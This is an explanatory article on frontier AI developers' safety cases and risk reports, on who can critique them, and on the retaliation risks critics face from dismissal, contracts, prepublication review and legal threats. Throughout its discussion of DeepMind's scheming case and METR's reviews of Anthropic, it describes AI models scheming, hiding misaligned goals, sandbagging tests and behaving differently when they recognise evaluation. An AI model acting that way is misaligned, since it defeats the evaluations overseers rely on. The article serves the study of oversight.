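# Anonymity and retaliation risk in public critiques of AI developers' safety cases

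## What a safety case is, and who is in a position to criticise one

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to publish documents about the dangers of those models. Some of these documents argue outright that a model is safe enough to use. Anyone may dispute the reasoning in public, but many of those with the expertise to do so work for a frontier developer, would like to, or rely on one for money or access to models. They may fear retaliation and prefer to write anonymously. Nobody appears to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they fear criticising a safety case, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related settings such as whistleblowing and academic peer review.

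### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. In other hazardous industries, safety had mostly meant following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, because the rules did little to make companies work out how their own systems might fail. A safety case requires the company to do that work and to persuade a reader who starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

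Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. In their illustrative sketch for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope covers one model under stated conditions. Once the model has improved beyond a set margin, the case no longer applies and the developer has to write a new one.

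A small example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model for coding, and worries that the model might deceive the people who check its work. The developer argues as follows:

1. The model cannot cause serious harm by deceiving its overseers.
2. To cause such harm, it would have to be very good at hiding what it does.
3. It is not very good at hiding what it does.
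4. In a set of tests that told it to slip a flaw past a reviewer, it nearly always failed.

The first three lines are claims, which the developer asks the reader to accept. The test results are evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the results to the opening claim, and in a full safety case it may run through dozens of intermediate claims.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out its reasoning: a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and Gemini's test results indicated that it did not have both.

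A critic challenges a safety case with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt one of its steps. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log showing that the coding model did slip a flaw past its reviewer. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the model may have failed a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may have given it too little time. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound. For instance, a model's failure on a handful of invented puzzles reveals little about what it could do with access to a whole company's code.

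The claim that serious harm requires skill at hiding can also be challenged. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues countered DeepMind's version of it with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 through a faulty software release that nobody had tried to conceal. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which redraws the Gemini argument as a tree of labelled claims, raises a similar doubt about the other requirement, situational awareness, because a misaligned model without it might still do damage.

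A critic who wants to show that the testers were careless usually needs to know how they ran the tests, but showing that the conclusion does not follow takes only the published text and some thought.

One sound objection can undermine an entire safety case. Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim with an open defeater (an unresolved objection) counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. If serious harm does not require concealment, the case for the coding model fails even if its test results are flawless. The developer then has to refute the objection, change the argument or the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt. A developer can also make a case look stronger than it is by raising and defeating weak objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends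 that whoever dismisses a defeater record the reason so that a reviewer can check it.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks its models pose, and it need not conclude that they are safe. Researchers disagree about whether risk reports or safety cases serve the public better. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of defending a model, at a company that would very likely proceed even if the defence failed. He prefers a report that gathers the evidence for and against danger, including incidents and interviews with employees. He takes seriously the objection that this is too lenient, because developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.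 Joshua Clymer, whose team wrote the early and influential *Safety Cases* (2024), has since called risk reports the better framing for the near term. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases because an explicit argument makes gaps easier to spot, though they acknowledge an old complaint that such cases give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Feakins and colleagues blame the way AI researchers have borrowed the method. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a case that relies on tests at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Like Greenblatt, these safety engineers describe a developer that has settled on its conclusion before it starts to write.

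In practice, the terms "safety case" and "risk report" overlap. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, used "risk report" for the same kind of document. If a risk report contains a safety argument, a critic can treat that part exactly like a safety case.

Anthropic has gone furthest of the large developers towards making publication routine. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has sections on the contents, publication, redaction and external review of risk reports. The company issued the first report under the policy's third version in February 2026. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluation organisation METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Google DeepMind has a safety case for Gemini, but Barrett, Bloomfield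 and colleagues could not establish whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as a research exercise.

OpenAI followed on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called safety cases "an aspirational north star". Its guidelines covered only the reinforcement-learning stage of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted, and the company invited feedback on them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Both posts describe a way of working, but an outsider who wants to find a defeater needs the argument for a particular model.

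### Why the argument needs critics

In the coding example, the developer designs the tests, decides how long the model gets, sets the threshold for failure and chooses which results to publish. It also earns money from the model if the conclusion holds. None of this is improper. The developer knows the system best, and Buhl and colleagues consider using that expertise an advantage of the format. But readers see only what the developer selected, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as the reasons a case written this way needs outside review.

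*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, compares the search for defeaters to an engineer's search for hazards and recommends it as a way to counter confirmation bias. A good developer will run that search itself, but it cannot easily supply a searcher who has no stake in the answer.

Developers largely decide for themselves whether to publish their safety cases. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all, and took care to keep their own critique constructive. Critics may therefore soften or withhold objections for reasons unrelated to their careers, so their silence is not necessarily evidence of fear.

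### Five kinds of critic

External review is the assessment of a safety case by people outside the developer, with or without the developer's cooperation. Insiders can also criticise a safety case. Critics differ in what information they can see and whose goodwill they need.

| Critic | What they can see | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Test logs, results left out of the document, internal disagreements | The developer, for salary and perhaps shares |
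| A rival developer's staff | The published document, read with experience of similar models | Their own employer, which may have its own safety arguments to defend |
| A paid or invited reviewer | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer, for access, the next invitation and sometimes fees |
| An academic | The published document, and tests on models open to the public | A university and funders, sometimes including a developer |
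| A student or trainee who hopes to be hired | Much the same as the academic, with less experience | Supervisors now, developers later |

People who know enough to criticise a safety case tend to lack independence. An employee may know which test result is misleading but be the person least free to mention it, particularly under a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of a company. A rival's employee has the technical background, but readers will question their motive, and the AI industry is small enough that they may later work for the company they criticised.

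Invited reviewers fall between insiders and outsiders. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, which an academic working from the website would not have had. Developers grant such access at their discretion and can withdraw it. To address this, Greenblatt proposes using reviewers with no financial conflict, and he raises the idea of a contract that would bar them from being paid by any AI company for five years. He adds that outsiders can more easily criticise a company for rejecting a particular third party than for how it staffs an internal team whose members they may not know.

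Academics are freer to criticise a safety case, but they face more risk if they want to produce their own evidence. Testing a model for weaknesses may break the developer's terms of use, so some researchers would first want a safe harbour, which is a promise by the developer not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

Students and trainees are probably the weakest critics on this list when it comes to undermining defeaters, but they can find undercutting ones, which require only the text. Some members of the team that reviewed DeepMind's case had never worked on a safety case before. A trainee's dependence is harder to see than an employee's, because it rests on a job that nobody has offered yet.

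### Retaliation, names and secrets

Retaliation is harm done to a person because they voiced criticism or reported a concern, and it ranges from dismissal to a quiet refusal to hire. A developer's blunt published rebuttal is part of the argument and does not by itself count as retaliation. The motive for a harm can be difficult to establish. For example, a developer that rejects a critic's job application usually has other candidates, so the critic may never learn whether the criticism was the reason.

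A critic who fears retaliation can withhold their name in several ways, which people often lump together as anonymity. An anonymous critique carries no name, so nobody can vouch for the critic. A pseudonymous critic publishes under a lasting invented name, so readers can judge each new post by the earlier ones. A confidential critic is known to an intermediary, such as an editor or a lawyer, but not to readers or the developer, and has to trust that intermediary. Greenblatt's proposal for risk reports instead asks for reviewers whose membership is public.

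The information a critic reveals matters as much as whether they sign their name. A public critique is a published argument, by anyone, that a safety case or risk report does not support its conclusion. A whistleblower disclosure is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger, usually to a recipient named in law. In the coding example, a reader who objects that the tests cannot rule out deliberate failure is making a critique, and everything needed to check the objection is in the published document. An engineer who tells a regulator that the team ran the tests ten times and published only the most reassuring run is making a disclosure. Outsiders could not have worked that out, so the report's value depends entirely on the engineer's access and honesty.

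The boundary between critique and disclosure is least clear for employees. Suppose a developer's engineer writes a blog post that draws only on the published safety case and argues that the test results look too uniform to be typical. The post appears to be a critique, but the employer may suspect that the engineer used inside knowledge to decide where to look, and may treat the post as a leak. Whistleblower law mainly concerns disclosures, so the engineer might have more legal protection for revealing a secret than for criticising a published document.

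## Critiques already published: who signed them and what followed

Most of the detailed criticism of safety arguments published by November 2026 concerns Google DeepMind and Anthropic, largely because they had published the most to criticise. Some critics worked only from the text on a developer's website, others needed the developer's cooperation, and a few were paid by the developer. All of them signed their work, sometimes with an organisation's name.

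### Critics who worked from the published text

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated 23 April 2026, has seven named authors. Six belonged to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. One of the six, Robin Bloomfield, is also at City St George's, University of London, and co-wrote the *Assurance 2.0* manifesto. The seventh, Henry Papadatos, listed his affiliation as SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI companies' safety policies. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the work for three months, roughly four person-months.

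The seven critics needed little from DeepMind, which had already published the safety case and its tests. Mary Phuong, the first author of the case, clarified its top-level claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. None of the seven listed a frontier developer as an affiliation, though affiliations don't show whether any of them hoped to work for one.

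The reviewers struggled at first to establish what DeepMind was claiming. The company had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming but had set no threshold for severity, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also the tools, memory and software around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A model that fails a set of stealth tests might be safe enough to deploy to a few research teams but not across the whole company.

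The reviewers then challenged the premise that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. It said this was supported by threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. Besides Knight Capital, they cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that its case concerned deliberate harm. That would only partly answer the criticism, because a saboteur who can pass off a bad update as a mistake needs little more stealth than someone who makes a real one.

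The reviewers found the test results a little more convincing. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. It had also listed several defeaters that it called important, without estimating the risk they left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Some of the abilities in question, such as situational awareness, make a model more useful, so the company will presumably keep trying to build them even though its safety case relies on the model lacking them.

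Overall, the reviewers found important gaps when they held the document to the standard for a real deployment decision. If the company only meant to try out a method, it never set out to fill some of those gaps.

The reviewers worded these criticisms gently because they feared discouraging developers from publishing. They called DeepMind's release of its tests commendable and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to the company. DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists *Lessons from External Review* on its website.

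Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, and between them they spotted many of the problems they later developed in the structured work. How much each person spotted depended on their experience with AI, model testing and safety engineering. A newcomer working alone would probably have written a thinner critique, even with no risk of retaliation.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan also signed their critique, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the habits of a field rather than one company's document. That is probably safer, since no single developer has much reason to take offence. It also gives developers little reason to reply, and none appears to have done so.

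The independent writer Zvi Mowshowitz, known online as thezvi, criticizes individual documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the report Anthropic issued in August 2026, he objected that the report described the situation as of 15 July, a delay he considered long at the current pace of development. He also pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the report but had not. Anyone could check both points against the published text, and he needed no one's permission to make them.

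### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has criticised Anthropic's arguments with far more access than any of these writers had. Anthropic gave it unredacted drafts and answered its questions, but kept the right to veto publication of at least two of the reviews. METR is not short of money, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it still depends on developers for their unpublished test results.

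The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that conclusion and judged the evidence rigorous enough to support it. Its main disagreement was about how much Anthropic's tests could reveal. METR thought it possible in theory, though unlikely, that Opus 4 did a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests making this obvious. Anthropic had also cited the ease of tricking the model into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, but METR saw little connection between the two.

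An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed problems in its report and answered other objections in writing or in conversation. Review ought to work this way, but as a result the public sees the repaired argument and a critique that leaves out the faults Anthropic fixed. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on, a question few outsiders could put to a developer.

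METR's next review, in March 2026, concerned the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had sent one version of its report in February and another on 3 March, and METR published a review of each. In the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time with two major objections.

METR was concerned that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave accordingly, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals. METR knew of some misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was also concerned that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do, beyond a small survey of its own employees. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the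 assessment. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

In this case too, METR softened an objection before publication. It had a significant concern that Anthropic's training might reward power-seeking, and downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic shared unpublished results of its checks. METR disclosed the change, but readers have to trust its judgment that the downgrade was justified.

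### The review that found the evidence inadequate

METR was much more critical of a different Anthropic document, from February 2026, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer very informative because the models did too well on them, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

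The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it as a main input on whether the model had reached the company's next safety level. METR thought this might nudge them towards reassuring answers.

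Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The five employees' doubts were evidence against the company's conclusion, and the company itself asked them to explain those doubts, although none of them had set out to criticise a safety argument.

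METR also disputed the logic. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR replied that a model could speed up AI progress enormously by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction. This objection is an undercutting defeater because ruling out full automation would not rule out the danger.

METR judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR accepted both the reasoning and the conclusion. Its judgement here was also milder than "inadequate" alone suggests, since METR had a category for flaws severe enough to make it reject a report's key conclusion and did not use it.

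METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April and published both on 8 May. The original judged the report as it then stood. The updated version judged the report as METR expected it to read once Anthropic had made corrections, and it left out two objections:

- Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five whom it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR classed this as a significant issue.
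- Anthropic had described the software improvements in the question without the word "modest", which slightly overstated the result. METR classed this as a minor issue.

Everything else stayed the same, including the verdict. Anthropic could fix a miscount by editing a sentence, but not a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%". METR recommended that readers use the original version.

### How Anthropic responded

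Anthropic kept working with METR after the May review. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 and then reviewed two sections of the August risk report. The first of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers described it as relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

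Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It therefore doubted part of Anthropic's conclusion, whereas in May it had shared the conclusion but faulted the evidence for it.

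Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's findings on the pace of Anthropic's research matched his own. He conceded that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Readers cannot check that argument against the redacted material. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complained that the missing parts included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

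After the harshest review in the series, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is direct and encouraging evidence of how one developer treated one critic, but it is limited. Anthropic had invited METR in, and dropping a well-known reviewer straight after a bad verdict would have looked terrible. An unknown researcher has no such protection.

METR's reviews also differ in whether they name individuals. The bibliography of *Lessons from External Review* credits the March review to Jurkovic, Wijk, Barnes, Foster and Chen. The October review lists its three contributors at the top, while the research-automation reviews of May and November carry only the organisation's name. A group byline of this kind does not hide the critics from the developer. For the May review, a small METR team discussed the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Withholding names from the public may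 spare an analyst some unwanted attention online, but it cannot protect them from any retaliation by Anthropic, which already knows who they are.

Individual staff sometimes write under their own names. After the November report came out, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That is blunter than her colleagues' "plausible", although she was describing the present and they had been judging July's models.

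### Employees who review their own company

Anthropic has also published criticism by its own staff. When Bowman and three colleagues released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company published two reviews with it, one by METR and an internal one signed by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. The internal review came from the Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose work includes checking safety arguments made by their colleagues at Anthropic.

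Anthropic also controls what the public sees of its internal reviews. It prepared a redacted version of the 2025 review, and METR saw both that version and the original. In 2026, METR received drafts of further internal reviews as part of the non-public material for its own review.

Ziegler and Hubinger show that an employee can publish a signed criticism of a safety argument. But they had been asked to criticise it, which changes the risk. A member of a stress-testing team who finds a flaw in the argument has done the job well, while an engineer in another department who posts the same objection on a blog, unasked, has embarrassed the company and may have broken a rule about outside publication. How a company treats the team member is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat the engineer.

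Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude has no career to lose, but it was made by the company under review, so it is doubtful that it is more independent than a human reviewer.

### The critiques nobody published

None of these critics appears to have reported retaliation for what they wrote. But the published record includes only people who went ahead and published, so it can't show that signing a critique is safe or that few people are afraid to do it.

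Readers can't tell from signed critiques, however carefully they read them, how many other researchers stayed silent out of fear. If ten researchers notice a serious flaw in a safety case and all ten publish under their own names, the public sees ten signed critiques. The public would also see ten if a hundred researchers noticed the flaw and ninety decided that publishing wasn't worth the risk.

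The same problem affects the evidence on what happens to critics afterwards. People with secure jobs, or with $71 million behind them, can take the risk of publishing and may well come to no harm. Those who stayed silent might have fared worse if they had published. If researchers judge their own risks well, those who publish will rarely suffer retaliation, whether or not it is a real danger for everyone else.

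*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a long reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Nathan Calvin, an advocate who had attacked the company's record on safety and regulation. Amodei thanked him, admitted some mistakes and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size were not harshly criticised "basically every day". He then disputed much of what Calvin had written. The reply was civil, but Calvin is a prominent person whose work is to scrutinise AI companies, so it doesn't show how a hiring manager would treat an unknown applicant who had published a similar post under their own name.

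None of the critiques described here came from an employee of a rival developer writing in that capacity, or from a student working alone. No unsigned critique of a frontier developer's safety case seems to have surfaced either, even though people have published anonymous attacks on AI safety organisations. If fear were widespread, one might expect at least a few critics to have published without a name, so the absence is slight evidence against the idea that many people are holding back. The evidence is weak because an anonymous post about a technical document is easy to overlook, and critics who worry that their knowledge or style would identify them may prefer to write nothing.

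Researchers can also stay silent for reasons other than fear of retaliation. The review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months, and most researchers have other work to do. There were few safety cases to criticise before 2025. Some people have probably sent their objections privately to the developer.

Employees who speak up as they leave a company can reveal some of what might otherwise stay hidden. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he announced that he had resigned that week and wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". He criticized their culture rather than any step in a particular safety argument, though few people were probably better placed to know where the arguments were weak. His job may have kept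 him quiet until then, or he may have come to his view late and left because of it.

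## How criticism can cost a researcher

The best-documented disputes over retaliation by AI developers concern security practices, exit contracts, a corporate restructuring and a California bill. None began with a critique of a safety case, but they are still useful evidence, because a company that can dismiss someone over a security memo can also dismiss them for raising an objection to its safety case.

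The ways of harming a critic differ mainly in who can use them and how much anyone else would notice.

| Route | Who can use it | Which critics it reaches | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer | Its own staff | The departure, but rarely the reason |
| Contract terms | The employer, even after the person leaves | Current and former staff, and reviewers who sign an agreement | Usually nothing until somebody leaks the contract |
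| Review before publication | The employer | Its own staff | Nothing, if the critique never appears |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer | Reviewers and researchers who need its models or unpublished results | Very little |
| Refusal of a job, reference or grant | Any employer, referee or funder | Anyone who applies, juniors above all | Almost nothing |
| Legal threats | Anyone who can pay a lawyer | Anyone, including complete outsiders | Whatever the recipient reveals or a court publishes |
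| Public attack | Anyone with an audience | Named people and organisations | Nearly everything except who paid for it |

### Dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information first reported that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner later gave a longer account in a podcast interview, which the AI news site Transformer reported in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against model theft were "egregiously insufficient", and had shown it to colleagues and a few senior managers. He said that after a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

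OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner months later, over a different document. He had sent some ideas about safety and security to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI objected that the document revealed a plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timeline and that he had removed anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him again.

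According to NDTV's *The former employee was questioned by a lawyer about his views*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the concerns the former employee had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal.

Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner shared a document outside the company. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have punished an employee less harshly for this if they had never gone over their managers' heads. A third motive is possible, since Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive after the board removed him. Aschenbrenner said a company lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty. thezvi warned at the time in *OpenAI #8* that most of these details come from one side.

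An employer that wants to punish a critic can often find a rule the critic has broken, and an employee who did leak something can often point to some earlier criticism. Someone at a developer who asks friends outside to check whether a possible defeater is sound could end up in a dispute over whether they were punished for the criticism or for the leak.

Few researchers could count on doing as well after a dismissal as Aschenbrenner did. Fortune (2025) reported that he published a widely read essay on the future of AI two months later and built a hedge fund on its thesis.

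### Contract terms

Technology companies pay staff partly in equity, which employees earn in stages. Employees have already earned their vested equity and will receive their unvested equity only if they stay.

OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a policy that became public in May 2024. The Information reports that the company has since dropped it. While the policy was in force, a former employee who published a harsh critique of OpenAI's safety arguments might have risked losing years of past pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave up his equity so that he could speak freely.

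Altman confirmed that the terms existed. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision. Fortune (2024) quotes him as calling it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

Even if OpenAI never took back any shares, the clause may have kept people quiet, because the threat only had to be believable. If every would-be critic except Kokotajlo had signed and said nothing, the company would have had no reason to enforce it.

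Dropping the policy protected equity that staff had already earned, but it did less for unvested equity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed staff may lose lucrative future payouts. That risk can worry employees even if their contracts contain no non-disparagement clause.

Meta has used a contract against a critic who had already left the company. Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a memoir, *Careless People*. Company staff denounced the book on social media, and the company then enforced an arbitration clause that bars her from promoting it. When an onstage conversation in London turned to Facebook, she mimed sealing her lips and gestured to the other speaker to answer. Her book had nothing to do with a safety case, but a similar clause could stop a former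 safety researcher from discussing one.

### Review before publication

A developer that reviews its employees' writing can stop a critique before it is published. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances and had little to do with whether the work was right. This affected which projects people took on, he said, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company won't clear. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation.

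Miles Brundage made a milder version of the complaint under his own name when he left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. Fortune (2024) noted that his post contained no overt attack on OpenAI, and that he thanked Altman, among others, for comments on a draft. It counts somewhat in the company's favour that Brundage still published the complaint after Altman had read it, although Brundage was senior and already leaving.

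OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has said that staff are free to express views on regulation even when they disagree with the company. A paper that draws on unpublished test results is harder to permit than an opinion about a bill, because the results might help a competitor or an attacker, so developers have good reasons to check it before publication. But the reviewers who remove trade secrets can also remove embarrassing findings, and readers will not know which was removed.

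Other AI companies probably have this problem too. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi claims that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing the risk of human extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. He says this is especially true of Anthropic, but he is a commentator reporting an impression. Anthropic has published signed criticism of its risk report by two employees, though it had asked for the criticism.

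Review also takes away an employee's chance to publish anonymously later. If an engineer submits a critique of the company's safety case, the reviewers reject it, and an unsigned post with the same argument appears a month later, the company will suspect that engineer first.

### Access, jobs and grants

Invited reviewers depend on what a developer will show them. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and saw private evidence about how well each company could control its AI agents. Each company could then approve which private evidence METR made public.

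A developer that resented the result could retaliate without expelling METR, by declining to take part in the next report. It could cite security or a shortage of staff, and either reason might be true. Readers would notice only if they had expected the company to take part.

In METR's own experience with Anthropic, however, its harshest review was followed by more access. University researchers have less bargaining power than METR. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study the most advanced models.

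More researchers worry about jobs and grants, because almost every junior researcher needs one or the other. AI safety is a small field in which, according to Transformer, friends, partners and former colleagues are spread across the developers and the organisations that scrutinise them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew because it saved time. Nothing suggests that he has punished anyone. But where employers rely on acquaintances, someone can tell a hiring manager in one phone call that an applicant is "difficult", without the applicant ever knowing.

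Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the effects of transformative AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer. A funder that worries about AI risk has little obvious reason to punish someone for finding a flaw in a developer's safety case, and might well welcome the criticism, but it might be less receptive to an argument that the research it funds is a waste of money. A researcher it turned down, for whatever reason, would have few comparable places to apply.

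### Legal threats

Critics who have never worked for a developer and want nothing from one can still face legal threats. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, ran a campaign in 2025 asking developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that the group had offered the company help before and after the campaign began, and that he was comfortable with the group's legal position. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so its account is missing.

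OpenAI's subpoenas are much better documented. In 2025, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent nonprofits a number of subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode received two in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them to his home.

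Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblower protection. Calvin said that OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode.

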